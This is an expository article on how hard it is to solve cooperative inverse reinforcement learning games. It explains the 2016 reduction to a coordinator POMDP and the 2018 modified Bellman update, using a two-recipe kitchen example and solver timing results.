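# How hard it is to solve cooperative inverse reinforcement learning games, and what the solvers achieved

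## The game and what it means to solve it

A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game, or assistance game, is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person whose goal it does not know. The two players are a human (H) and a robot (R), also called the assistant, which can be any AI system. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity, θ, that only the human can see. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the game as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, which is how to get a machine to pursue what people actually want.

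The name comes from an older technique, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which assumes that a person acts well and infers the reward function that would make their behaviour the best choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two faults in using it for alignment. A robot that watches a person reach for coffee every morning, and adopts the reward it infers, ends up trying to get coffee for itself. And a person who makes coffee efficiently, as if alone, teaches the robot poorly, because they never show it where the spare supplies are or what to do when something goes wrong. The game removes the first fault by always making the human's reward the robot's objective. It removes the second because the human gains by helping the robot learn.

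The game is computationally hard to solve because the human's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends in turn on how she chooses her actions.

### The rules

Formally, the game is a tuple

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, r\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

with these parts:

- S, the set of world states, which both players can see;
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the robot;
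- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions;
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters, and r(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward function, which is complete once θ is fixed;
- P₀(s₀, θ), the distribution from which chance draws the first state and the parameter;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards (γ = 1 leaves them whole).

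Play begins with the draw from P₀. The human sees θ and the robot does not, but both know P₀, so the robot knows which goals are likely. In each round, both players look at the state, choose their actions, receive the same reward and see what the other did. The state then changes at random, with probabilities given by T, and the next round begins with the same θ.

A policy is a complete strategy. The human's policy maps θ and the history of states and actions to an action. The robot's policy maps only the history to an action, and the history excludes the rewards, even though the robot earns them. A robot that could see its reward after every move might work out θ without watching the human.

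*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) sets the game in a kitchen. A human and a robot cook with bread, meat and tomatoes. The human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes). At each step, each of them prepares one unit of one ingredient, or nothing. Both get a reward of 1 if they make the recipe she wants and 0 otherwise. She cannot tell the robot which recipe she wants, a restriction that represents the difficulty people have in specifying what they want. Θ is the set of recipes, a world state is the count of each ingredient prepared so far, and the robot initially assigns every recipe the same probability.

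Suppose the cooks have two steps, so together they can prepare at most four units. Soup needs all four, so they can't make it if even one unit is wrong. Neither cook can finish either dish alone.

### Beliefs, plans and alpha-vectors

Suppose a human and a robot share a kitchen, and the human cooks by habit. Her choice depends on the recipe she wants and what is already on the counter, and she gives no thought to the robot. If the robot knows her habits, it can treat her as part of its environment, so the problem is not yet a game. It is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for one agent that cannot see the full state. Here, the state consists of the counter and the recipe. The robot sees the counter and gets evidence about the recipe from the human's actions.

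In a hypothetical example, a human who wants a sandwich makes bread at both steps. A human who wants soup tosses a coin to choose between bread and tomatoes at the first step, then makes tomatoes at the second.

The robot's *belief* is its probability distribution over what it cannot see, here which of the two recipes the human wants. Each recipe starts at one half. After each human action, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each recipe by the chance that someone who wanted it would have acted that way, then rescales so that the total is 1. If she opens with tomatoes, the probability of soup rises to 1. If she opens with bread, the sandwich gets ½ × 1 and the soup ½ × ½, so the probability of a sandwich rises to two thirds. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain that the belief is a sufficient statistic,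 meaning that once an agent has it, no further detail about the past would raise its expected reward.

A *conditional plan* σ = (a, v) consists of an action a for now and a rule v that assigns a further plan to each thing the robot may observe next. Here are two for the kitchen:

- Plan A: make meat. If the human made bread, wait. If she made tomatoes, make bread.
- Plan B: make meat. If the human made bread, make tomatoes. If she made tomatoes, make bread.

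Plan A always yields a sandwich when she wants one, and yields soup only when the coin came up tomatoes. Plan B always yields soup and never a sandwich. With γ = 1 and the values in the order sandwich, soup, Plan A is worth (1, ½) from an empty counter and Plan B is worth (0, 1). Each of these lists is an *alpha-vector*, which gives the value of one conditional plan in each state. To value a plan under uncertainty, the robot averages the entries, weighted by its belief. If she is equally likely to want either dish, Plan A is worth ¾ and Plan B ½. Plan B is better only when the probability that she wants a sandwich is below one third.

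The general formula for an alpha-vector is the Bellman backup, or Bellman update, for POMDPs:

$$\alpha_\sigma(x) = r(x) + \gamma \sum_{x'} \sum_{z} P(x', z \mid x, a)\, \alpha_{v(z)}(x')$$

Here x is the full state, x′ is the next state and z is the observation. The value of following σ from x is the reward at x plus the discounted average value of the plan that comes next. For Plan A and a human who wants soup, the reward at the start is 0. With probability ½ she makes bread and the robot continues with "wait", which is worth 0. With probability ½ she makes tomatoes and the robot continues with "make bread", which is worth 1, so the total value is ½.

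The standard exact solver, value iteration, starts at the last step and works backwards. It builds longer plans out of shorter ones, computes each plan's alpha-vector by the backup, and prunes the plans, keeping only those that are best at some belief. Without pruning, the method would be unworkable. The textbook chapter *Exact Belief State Planning* gives the number of different h-step plans as |A| to the power (|O|^h − 1)/(|O| − 1), for an agent with |A| actions and |O| possible observations. The robot cook has four actions and four possible observations, so it has 1,024 two-step plans, about four trillion three-step plans, and roughly 10^51 four-step plans. Pruning can remove most plans. In the chapter's own example, in which the agent can feed, sing to or ignore a crying baby, only two of the 27 two-step plans are ever the best choice.

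A human who takes the robot's plan into account may act differently. If she wants soup and knows that the robot follows Plan A, she can see that bread would mislead it, so she always opens with tomatoes. Plan A's alpha-vector then changes from (1, ½) to (1, 1), although the plan and the kitchen are the same. The probabilities P(x′, z | x, a) in the backup now depend on the robot's whole plan, including its later actions, whereas a POMDP needs them fixed in advance. Malik and colleagues identify this dependence as the reason the kitchen with a responsive human is no longer a POMDP.

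A CIRL game is a *Dec-POMDP*, a decentralized POMDP, in which several agents share one reward but each must act on its own observations. Dec-POMDPs are much harder to plan for than single-agent POMDPs, in large part because they lack a belief, the single estimate that sums up a lone agent's history. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that such an estimate is not generally available when there are several agents. Each agent has seen different things, and what it should do depends on what the others have seen. A CIRL game is a mild case because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues exploited this in 2016 by having an imaginary coordinator plan for both players.

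### Three meanings of "solve"

Solving a CIRL game can mean computing an *optimal policy pair*, the two strategies that together earn the highest expected reward. In the two-step kitchen, several pairs are optimal, and each earns 1. In one of them, the robot learns nothing. It makes meat and then bread whatever happens, and the human supplies the rest. This works only because both recipes contain at least one meat and one bread. Every optimal pair presupposes an agreement between the players, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe such a pair as the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human sees θ.

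A less ambitious goal is to compute the robot's *best response*, the strategy that earns the most against one given human. This requires a model of her behaviour but is otherwise an ordinary POMDP. Against the human of habit, the best response is Plan A, which earns ¾. The robot can't do better, because when she opens with bread it can't tell apart two cases that call for different second moves. Only a change in her behaviour could gain the remaining ¼. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that classic IRL is also a best response, to a human who demonstrates the task expertly as if no robot existed. They also prove that in some games, once the robot interprets her that way, this human would do better to demonstrate differently. A best response to a plausible human may therefore not belong to any optimal pair.

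The players also face a problem of *coordination*, because they must independently arrive at strategies that fit each other, with no prior agreement. Suppose the human wants soup, and meat and tomatoes are already on the counter. The soup still needs one portion of bread and one more of tomatoes. The robot can make the bread and the human the tomatoes, or the other way round, and each division of labour belongs to some optimal pair of strategies. If the robot follows one pair and the human the other, they make the same ingredient and don't complete the soup, even though both know by now that it should be soup. Strategies can also fit each other and still earn 0. If each player expects the other to do nothing, then doing nothing is a best response for both, because neither can finish a dish alone.

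Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that computing an optimal policy pair is "not the same as 'solving'" the game, because a real robot has to cope with coordination problems and with uncertainty about the other player's strategy. In their conclusion they called it "clearly infeasible in reality" to program both actors with a set policy, though they thought the result might help in training people to be better teachers. They left coordination to future work, and computing optimal pairs faster does not by itself make progress on it.

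### What "intractable" claims

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by the resources that their worst cases demand as the input grows. For planning, the question is whether some policy earns at least a given total reward within a given number of steps. A problem counts as efficiently solvable, and belongs to the class P, if some algorithm always answers in polynomial time, meaning that the running time stays below a fixed power of the input's size. Three larger classes matter here:

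- NP: every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE: a computer can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.
- NEXP: every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, and the proof itself may be exponentially long.

A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. A hard problem that also belongs to the class is *complete*, so the complete problems are the hardest in the class.

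*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) places the planning problems on this scale, for horizons shorter than the number of states. Planning is P-complete when a single agent sees everything, PSPACE-complete when part of the state is hidden (a POMDP), and NEXP-complete when the information is divided among two or more agents (a Dec-POMDP). Because P and NEXP are known to differ, no polynomial-time algorithm for general Dec-POMDPs can exist, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time, on the order of 2 to the power 2^n. For POMDPs and NP-hard problems, the absence of a polynomial-time algorithm is widely believed but unproven.

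The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture, stated that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, takes exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm, found by its AI, that refutes the hypothesis by solving 3-SAT in subexponential time. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, a Czech news report, the proof checker Lean verified the result with a slightly weaker time bound that still refutes the hypothesis. The algorithm does not run in polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open. NP-hardness is still good evidence against a polynomial algorithm, but since 3-SAT has a subexponential algorithm, NP-hardness alone does not show that a problem needs exponential time.

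A problem is intractable if every algorithm that solves it has a worst-case running time that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the input. A particular instance, such as a kitchen with five recipes, may still be easy to solve, and a good approximate answer may be easy to find.

The NEXP result also doesn't settle how hard CIRL games are. Every CIRL game is a Dec-POMDP, so Dec-POMDP algorithms can solve it, and the difficulty of Dec-POMDPs is an upper bound on the difficulty of CIRL games. A lower bound requires translating problems already known to be hard into CIRL games. Much of the difficulty between these bounds could come from the choice of algorithm, and work on solvers since 2016 has largely been about finding out how much of the computation the problem itself requires.

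## Turning two players into one planner: the 2016 reduction

The kitchen is no longer a POMDP once the human responds to the robot's plan, because the probabilities in the Bellman backup then depend on that plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the probabilities fixed again by treating the human's choices as part of the planner's decision instead of part of the environment. Their planner, an idea they took from control theory, is an imaginary coordinator that decides for both players but does not know θ.

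### The common-information approach

*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) studies teams of controllers, as in a sensor network or a smart grid, that share some of their data and keep the rest private. The coordinator sees only the *common information*, which is whatever all the controllers know. It issues each controller a *prescription*, a function that assigns an action to each possible value of the controller's private data, because the right action can depend on data the coordinator can't see. The controller then takes the action assigned to the data it actually has.

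In their smallest example, two controllers both see one common signal, each sees one private signal, and each picks an action. All signals and actions are 0 or 1. A controller's strategy must give an action for each of the four combinations of signals, so each controller has 16 strategies and there are 256 pairs. The coordinator reads the common signal first, then gives each controller a prescription, which assigns an action to each of the two values of the private signal. That leaves four prescriptions per controller and 16 pairs. The expected cost is a sum of two terms, one for each value of the common signal, so the coordinator can minimise each term separately and compare 16 + 16 = 32 pairs instead of 256.

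For multi-step problems, Nayyar and colleagues proved that the coordinator's task is a POMDP. Its actions are prescriptions, its observations are the data the controllers newly share, and its hidden state is the state of the world plus everyone's private data. They also proved that every set of strategies for the controllers has a matching strategy for the coordinator with the same expected cost, and vice versa, so solving the POMDP solves the team's problem.

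The coordinator doesn't have to exist as a separate agent because, as *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) explains, each player can run a copy of it. The copies receive the same public observations, so they produce the same prescriptions, and each player applies the prescription meant for it.

In general the method still requires far too much computation, because private data accumulate. Suppose that two players each privately see one of two signals per round. After ten rounds each player has 1,024 possible private histories, and the coordinator has to maintain a belief over more than a million pairs of them. The number of possible prescriptions grows even faster, reaching 4^1,024 for a player with four actions and 1,024 histories. *Information State Embedding in Partially Observable Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the approach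 generally intractable because of this exponential growth in private information.

### Why a CIRL game is a favourable case

Private data doesn't accumulate in a CIRL game, because the only private data is θ, which never changes. The coordinator therefore prescribes a *decision rule* δ for the human, a table that gives one action for each possible θ. It prescribes a single action for the robot, which has no private data.

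The coordinator's POMDP has these parts:

- hidden states (s, θ), of which there are |S|·|Θ|;
- actions (δ, a^R), a decision rule for the human and an action for the robot;
- transitions that keep θ fixed and draw the next world state from T(s′ | s, δ(θ), a^R);
- observations, namely the human's action and the new world state;
- rewards r(s, δ(θ), a^R; θ).

The probabilities no longer depend on anyone's later plans. Once the coordinator has chosen δ, a human with parameter θ takes the action δ(θ), whatever the robot plans to do afterwards. The human still adapts to the robot, now because the coordinator picks her rules and the robot's actions together.

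In the two-step kitchen, the counter can hold up to four units of three ingredients, which gives 35 possible counters. With two recipes, the coordinator has 70 possible states, and playing ten rounds would not increase the number of recipes it must consider. The coordinator can see the counter, so it is uncertain only about the recipe. Malik and colleagues point out that this makes the problem a *mixed-observability* Markov decision process, a kind of POMDP for which planners can work with smaller beliefs.

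The reduction benefits from one-sided information, meaning that one player knows everything the other knows. *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (2024) cites the CIRL papers of 2016 and 2018 among the work that recognised this structure as tractable for two players. The advantage disappears if the players also see different things as the game goes on, because private data then accumulate again and the hidden state must include them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies games of this kind, in which both the human and the assistant may have only partial observations.

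### The coordinator in the kitchen

The coordinator begins with an empty counter and a belief of one half for each recipe. Malik and colleagues give an example of a single action it might take: the human makes bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup, while the robot makes bread. The coordinator then watches what she does. Because it chose the rule itself, it knows exactly which recipes are consistent with her action, and Bayes' rule becomes very simple:

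$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\cdot \mathbb{1}[\delta(\theta) = a^H]$$

The last factor is 1 if the rule gives her observed action for that θ, and 0 otherwise. Each observation therefore rules out the recipes for which the rule gives a different action, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. For example, if she makes tomatoes, only soup is left.

With h rounds to go, the value of a world state s and a belief b is

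$$V_h(s,b) = \max_{\delta,\,a^R} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\Big[ r(s,\delta(\theta),a^R;\theta) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,\delta(\theta),a^R)\, V_{h-1}(s', b_{\delta(\theta)}) \Big]$$

where b with the subscript δ(θ) is the belief after the human takes that action, and V₀ is 0. The formula contains no separate payment for information. The coordinator values a revealing action only because of what the robot can do with the knowledge in later rounds.

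Comparing two opening moves, with two steps to go and γ = 1, shows this. In both, the robot makes meat. Under the first rule, the human makes bread if they want a sandwich and tomatoes if they want soup. If the human made bread, the sandwich needs one more unit of bread, so the human makes it and the robot waits. If the human made tomatoes, the soup needs bread and another unit of tomatoes, so each player makes one of them. The players finish the right meal in either case, so the move has a value of 1.

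Under the second rule, the human makes bread whichever dish she wants, so the belief stays at one half for each dish. The counter now holds bread and meat. A sandwich needs one more unit of bread, and soup needs two of tomatoes. The human can do her share in either case, but the robot must make tomatoes if she wants soup and must not if she wants a sandwich. It has to guess, so this move is worth ½.

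### What the theorem guarantees

By Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper, every CIRL game has a corresponding single-agent POMDP with |S|·|Θ| hidden states. For any policy pair in the game, some policy in the POMDP achieves the same discounted sum of rewards.

To be useful for planning, the result must also work in reverse, so that the players can carry out whatever the coordinator finds. Hadfield-Menell (2021) gives an argument for both directions in the doctoral dissertation *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. Given any policy pair and a history h, the coordinator can compute the robot's next action, because the robot's policy uses only what the coordinator has seen. It can't compute the human's action without θ, but it can output a decision rule that lists her action for every θ, δ(θ) = π^H(θ; h). Conversely, given any coordinator policy, the robot and the human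 can each run a copy. The robot performs its half of the output, and the human looks up her θ in the decision rule and performs the action she finds.

One of the published peer reviews of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper called the original proof "either wrong or not clear enough". The reviewer objected that the robot can't simulate a coordinator whose actions include a decision rule for the human. The objection is mistaken, because the robot can compute the rule without knowing θ, which is needed only to apply it. The robot also needs the rule to interpret what the human does next. The complaint about clarity was fairer, since another reviewer noticed that the paper and its supplement described the POMDP's states differently.

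Corollary 1 follows from the theorem. A single agent in a POMDP can act optimally using only its belief, and the robot can hold the same belief as the coordinator because it has seen everything the coordinator has. Some optimal policy pair therefore depends only on the current world state and the robot's belief about θ. The dissertation makes explicit that the human's policy also depends on θ itself.

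The reduction is useful even to people who never build the coordinator's POMDP. In the kitchen, the two cooks have 16 possible pairs of actions per round, so ten rounds can unfold in about a trillion ways. With two recipes, though, the robot's belief is a single number. An engineer can design a robot whose only inputs are the state of the counter and that number, and at least one optimal pair of policies will still be possible.

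The corollary also avoids the regress of agents forming beliefs about each other's beliefs, which Hadfield-Menell blames for the doubly exponential running time of general Dec-POMDPs. The human in a CIRL game has seen all the robot's evidence, so she can calculate its belief instead of guessing it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought the corollary justified approximate methods that use only the robot's belief. Their example is iterated best response, in which a program fixes one player's strategy, computes the other's best reply, then fixes that reply and improves the first strategy, repeating the process. The corollary does not guarantee that such a method reaches an optimum. Nayyar and colleagues warn that the procedure stops when neither player can improve the result alone, which in general falls short of the best the team could do.

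The guarantee also covers only optimal pairs, not the robot's best response to an arbitrary human. Nayyar and colleagues explain that if one player's strategy uses the whole shared history, the other may need the whole history to predict it. For example, suppose a cook always copies the robot's previous action. If the counter holds one unit of bread and one of meat, her next move depends on which of the two the robot made. The robot can't tell this from the counter or from a belief about recipes, so it has to remember what it made to work with her.

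### Both players have to follow the plan

The coordinator chooses the human's rules as freely as it chooses the robot's actions. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) concedes that nobody can program a person this way. The dissertation gives an example of what can go wrong. In its game, a human is equally likely to like or dislike lava. She first gives a demonstration on a map where lava makes no difference. The robot must then choose between a map with lava and one without.

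Several routes are equally good for the demonstration. If the human picks one at random, the robot learns nothing about whether she likes lava and can only guess. Since the robot ignores her choice of route, she has no reason to choose more carefully. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone. But if both understand that one route means she likes lava and another means she dislikes it, the robot always chooses correctly.

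Solving the coordinator's POMDP rules out the coin toss, because the search covers both players' strategies at once. The solution may still differ from the pair of strategies the human has in mind, because swapping the meanings of the two routes gives another optimal pair, in which the robot reads the same demonstration the opposite way. If the players follow different pairs, as the two cooks did with the soup, the robot chooses wrongly every time.

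*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes the same point about all games with a common payoff. Treating the players as one planner preserves the optimal value but loses the information about which of several optimal joint actions each player will select. Having each player run a copy of the coordinator solves this only if the copies break ties in the same way. Two robots from the same factory could do that. A person would have to compute the robot's belief and the coordinator's rule in every round, and then follow the rule.

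### The price in actions

Even with two perfectly obedient players, the reduction is costly to run. A decision rule chooses one of |A^H| actions separately for each θ, so there are |A^H|^|Θ| rules. The coordinator pairs each rule with each robot action, which gives it

$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|}\cdot|A^R|$$

actions in all. With two ingredients and the option of doing nothing, each cook has three actions. For two recipes, the coordinator has 3² × 3 = 27. For six recipes it has 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187, although neither cook has gained a single new thing to do.

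Malik and colleagues ran standard exact value iteration on the reduced problem in this setting, on a machine with 16 GB of memory:

| Recipes | Decision rules | Coordinator's actions | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 27 | 4.4 seconds |
| 3 | 27 | 81 | 395 seconds |
| 4 | 81 | 243 | ran out of memory |
| 5 | 243 | 729 | ran out of memory |
| 6 | 729 | 2,187 | ran out of memory |

The solver fails so early because the number of conditional plans grows much faster than the number of actions. A two-step plan contains four of the coordinator's actions, a first one and a follow-up for each of the three things the human may do. There are therefore 27⁴, or about 530,000, two-step plans for two recipes and about 23 trillion for six. A robot facing a human with fixed habits would have 81 two-step plans in either case.

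Each additional recipe triples the number of actions available to the coordinator, and twenty recipes would give it about ten billion. If θ can vary continuously, the number of decision rules is infinite. This was the case in the 2016 paper's navigation experiment, where θ was a list of 3 or 10 real numbers. For that experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues restricted the rewards to a linear form and computed the human's demonstrations with an approximate method instead of running their reduction.

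This problem also arises outside CIRL. *A Novel Point-based Algorithm for Multi-agent Control Using the Common Information Approach* (2023) reports that the coordinator's action space can be prohibitively large even for seemingly small problems. Its example is DecTiger, a standard test in which agents must work out which door hides a tiger. The example has at most three doors and a one-step delay before the agents share what they know.

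Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the reduced problem "may still be very challenging", because POMDPs are already hard and the action space is much larger. But they described the computation as significantly easier than solving a general Dec-POMDP, which is NEXP-complete in the worst case. Theorem 1 supports this claim for hidden states, but it doesn't limit the number of actions, which stopped the solver at four recipes in the kitchen problem. Many of those actions are useless, such as decision rules under which a human who wants a sandwich makes tomatoes, but standard value iteration still has to evaluate them. In 2018, Malik and colleagues removed decision rules from the search altogether.

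## The modified Bellman update of 2018

The 2016 coordinator picks a decision rule for the human and an action for the robot, then works out how the robot should respond to the human's action. Malik and colleagues reversed this order. Their planner first fixes the robot's conditional plan, which specifies a response to every action the human might take. It then directly calculates what a human who knows that plan should do for each goal, instead of searching through decision rules.

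The calculation is possible because the human knows everything except how chance events will turn out. She sees the counter, knows θ, and can foresee all the robot's moves once its plan is fixed.

### Reading the human's values off the plan

Value iteration builds long plans out of shorter ones. When the planner considers a robot plan σ = (a^R, v), it already has an alpha-vector for every shorter plan that might follow. Let x = (s, θ) be the full state, which in the kitchen means the counter and the recipe. If the human takes action a^H, the robot takes a^R, the state changes to some x′, and the robot continues with the plan v(a^H). The alpha-vector of v(a^H) has an entry for x′, and that entry is what the rest of the game is worth from there. Averaging over the possible next states gives the value of her action, known as its Q-value:

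$$Q_H(x, a^H, \sigma) = \sum_{x'} T(x, a^H, a^R, x')\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(x')$$

Here T is the game's transition probability, with θ held constant. In the kitchen, the two cooks' actions determine what is on the counter next, so the robot needs only one reply for each human action. In a game with random transitions, the robot's reply would also have to depend on the new world state.

A rational human takes the action with the highest Q-value. Putting that choice into the backup gives the modified Bellman update:

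$$\alpha_\sigma(x) = r(x) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{x'} T(x, a^H, a^R, x')\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(x')$$

The ordinary Bellman backup averages over the robot's possible observations, using probabilities that the planner needs in advance. The modified backup does not need these probabilities, because the planner computes the human's action separately for each plan it evaluates. Malik and colleagues describe the result as a POMDP whose dynamics vary over time and whose actions are only the robot's.

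Plan A from the two-step kitchen shows the update at work. The robot makes meat, then waits if the human made bread and makes bread if she made tomatoes. The human of habit never opened with meat or with nothing, so the plan had no reply to either; suppose that the robot waits in both cases. From an empty counter, with γ = 1, her Q-values are:

| She wants | Bread | Tomatoes | Meat | Nothing | Maximum |
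|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Soup | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The maxima give Plan A the alpha-vector (1, 1), the same as for the responsive human earlier, but the backup now computes it without her behavior having to be specified.

The update also lets the planner drop Plan B. Against the human who acted from habit, Plan B was better whenever a sandwich was unlikely enough. Against a rational human, Plan B still yields (0, 1), assuming again that the robot waits after meat or nothing, so Plan A is now at least as good for both recipes.

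### Why the answer is still optimal

The coordinator couldn't choose the human's action separately for each recipe, because the entries in a decision rule affect one another's value through the robot's belief. If the human starts with tomatoes only when she wants soup, the robot can infer that she wants soup, but it learns nothing if she would also start with tomatoes for a sandwich. The value of starting with tomatoes when she wants soup therefore depends on what she would have done if she had wanted a sandwich, so the coordinator had to evaluate each decision rule as a whole.

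Fixing the robot's plan first removes this dependence. Under Plan A the robot answers tomatoes with bread, whatever it believes. Tomatoes are then worth 1 to a human who wants soup, regardless of what she would have done with another goal. So for any fixed plan σ, the planner can fill in the table one entry at a time:

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, Q_H\big((s,\theta), \delta(\theta), \sigma\big) = \sum_{\theta} b(\theta) \max_{a^H} Q_H\big((s,\theta), a^H, \sigma\big)$$

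The left side requires a search through |A^H|^|Θ| tables, while the right side requires |Θ| separate searches through |A^H| actions. With six recipes and three actions, the right side requires comparing 18 numbers instead of 729 tables.

The backup no longer uses the belief, but the robot still gains from learning. The planner must still choose among the robot's plans, and a plan has a high average value only if the robot's reply to each human action suits the recipes for which the human would take that action. A plan in which the robot makes meat and then always waits is worth (1, 0), since the human can then finish a sandwich alone but not a soup. Plan A does better because the robot replies to tomatoes with the action that a human who wants soup needs.

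The argument also depends on the shared reward. An optimal pair of strategies maximises a single value, and the maximum is the same whichever player's strategy is optimised first. The planner can therefore look for the robot plan that does best when the human responds as well as she can. If she were pursuing a different reward, her best response to a plan might be bad for the robot, and the maximum in the update would no longer describe her behaviour.

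Malik and colleagues prove in a few lines that value iteration with the modified update computes an optimal policy for any CIRL game (Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper). The human knows θ, so she can compute her Q-values from the alpha-vectors. The inner maximum selects her best action, so no backup removes the optimal plan, and the best surviving plan must be optimal.

*Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* contains a fuller proof of the step from whole tables to single actions, for any number of players in a chain of command where each knows everything those below know. The proof considers one round, with the players' later strategies held fixed. It splits the joint choice into a series of choices, one per player, starting at the top. The expected reward is linear in the top player's decision rule, so the best rule consists of the best action for each thing that player might privately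 know. Substituting these actions gives a value for the choices of the next player down, and the argument repeats. In a CIRL game, the human is at the top, with θ as her private knowledge, and the robot is at the bottom with none. For Dec-POMDPs in general, even this one-round choice is NP-hard.

Malik and colleagues contrast their method with two of the earlier Dec-POMDP algorithms that also tried to discard unreasonable strategies. One considers only the states the agents can reach, and the other removes weakly dominated strategies. They write that neither guarantees an exponential saving with no loss of optimality, because neither uses the fact that one player has full information. Their update can also be combined with planners for mixed-observability problems.

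The approach of 2016 and 2018 doesn't apply when the better-informed player is also uncertain about the state, according to *Optimally Solving Two-Agent Decentralized POMDPs Under One-Sided Information Sharing* (Xie, Dibangoye and Buffet, 2020). The paper studies teams in which neither agent sees the full state, but one sees everything the other sees and does. That agent has to act on a belief about the state, and its partner needs a belief about that belief. When the two agents' observations together reveal the state, as they do in a CIRL game, the belief about a belief is no longer needed, and the paper's method becomes equivalent to the 2018 one.

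### Algorithm 1

Malik and colleagues set out the complete procedure as Algorithm 1. Its lines, in order, do the following:

1. Put the trivial plans into a set. These belong to the horizon T, when no moves remain.
2. Go back one time step, starting at T − 1 and ending at 0, and store the plans found so far as Γ_{t+1}.
3. Build Γ_t, the set of all plans that start at time t. Each one combines a robot action with some choice of a plan from Γ_{t+1} as the reply to each human action.
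4. For every new plan σ and every full state x, compute Q_H(x, a^H, σ) for each human action.
5. Compute the plan's value in that state, r(x) plus γ times the average of her Q-values, weighting each action by the probability π_H that she takes it. A rational human puts all the probability on the best action, so the average equals the maximum.
6. Prune Γ_t, then return to line 2 unless t = 0.
7. Choose the plan whose alpha-vector has the highest average under the initial belief b₀, and return the robot's action.

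The belief appears only in the last line. During the game, a robot that keeps the whole plan watches what the human does and follows the matching branch, so it doesn't need a belief.

Ties between actions matter less than they did for two copies of the coordinator, which had to break them in the same way. If two actions have the same Q-value, the human can take either, because the robot's plan includes a response to each and both lead to the same expected reward. But she still has to know which plan the robot is following, so faster computation has not removed the coordination problem.

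### What the update saves and what it leaves

According to Theorem 2 of the 2018 paper, the modified update cuts the time and memory for one step of value iteration by a factor of order |A^H|^|Θ|, the number of decision rules. In the kitchen with two ingredients, the factor is 9 for two recipes and 729 for six.

Malik and colleagues give two different accounts of why this matters. In the body of the paper they describe POMDP algorithms as "exponential in the size of the action space". In the proof of Theorem 2 they describe one step of value iteration as linear in the number of actions. The proof is right about the single step, as a standard analysis by Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, confirms. If |Γ_{t−1}| plans survive from the previous step, an exact backup creates up to

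$$|\Gamma_t| = |A|\cdot|\Gamma_{t-1}|^{|Z|}$$

new ones, where |Z| is the number of possible observations. Doubling the actions doubles the plans created in one step. Doubling the observations squares the second factor.

Over several steps the effect of extra actions compounds, because the number of plans from one step is raised to a power at the next. For a fixed horizon, the number of unpruned plans is a polynomial in the number of actions, whose degree grows exponentially with the horizon. It is therefore inaccurate to call the growth "exponential in the size of the action space", but the practical worry behind the phrase is sound. The saving compounds in the same way. With two recipes and two ingredients, the coordinator has 9 times as many one-step plans as the robot, and 9⁴, or 6,561, times as many two-step plans.

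The robot's own plans still multiply quickly. With three actions each, the unpruned robot plans number

- 3 for one step,
- 3 × 3³ = 81 for two steps,
- 3 × 81³ = 1,594,323 for three steps.

A fourth step would bring the total to about 10^19. The update made all these numbers independent of the number of recipes. But the human's actions are the robot's observations, so |A^H| still appears as an exponent, and the worst-case running time is still doubly exponential in the horizon. Pineau and colleagues report that, with good pruning, the number of surviving vectors in ordinary POMDPs often seems to grow only singly exponentially.

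Each additional recipe still makes every alpha-vector longer, because the vector has an entry for every combination of counter and recipe. This growth is linear and usually harmless. But if θ varies continuously, each vector would need infinitely many entries, so the exact method cannot store them, even though it never lists a decision rule.

### The exact experiment

Malik and colleagues also ran exact value iteration with the modified update on the two-ingredient cooking games. With two recipes it took 0.071 seconds, about 60 times faster than the standard version. With three it took 0.111 seconds instead of 394.5, about 3,500 times faster. The standard version had run out of memory on the games with four, five and six recipes, which the modified version solved in 0.158, 0.219 and 0.307 seconds.

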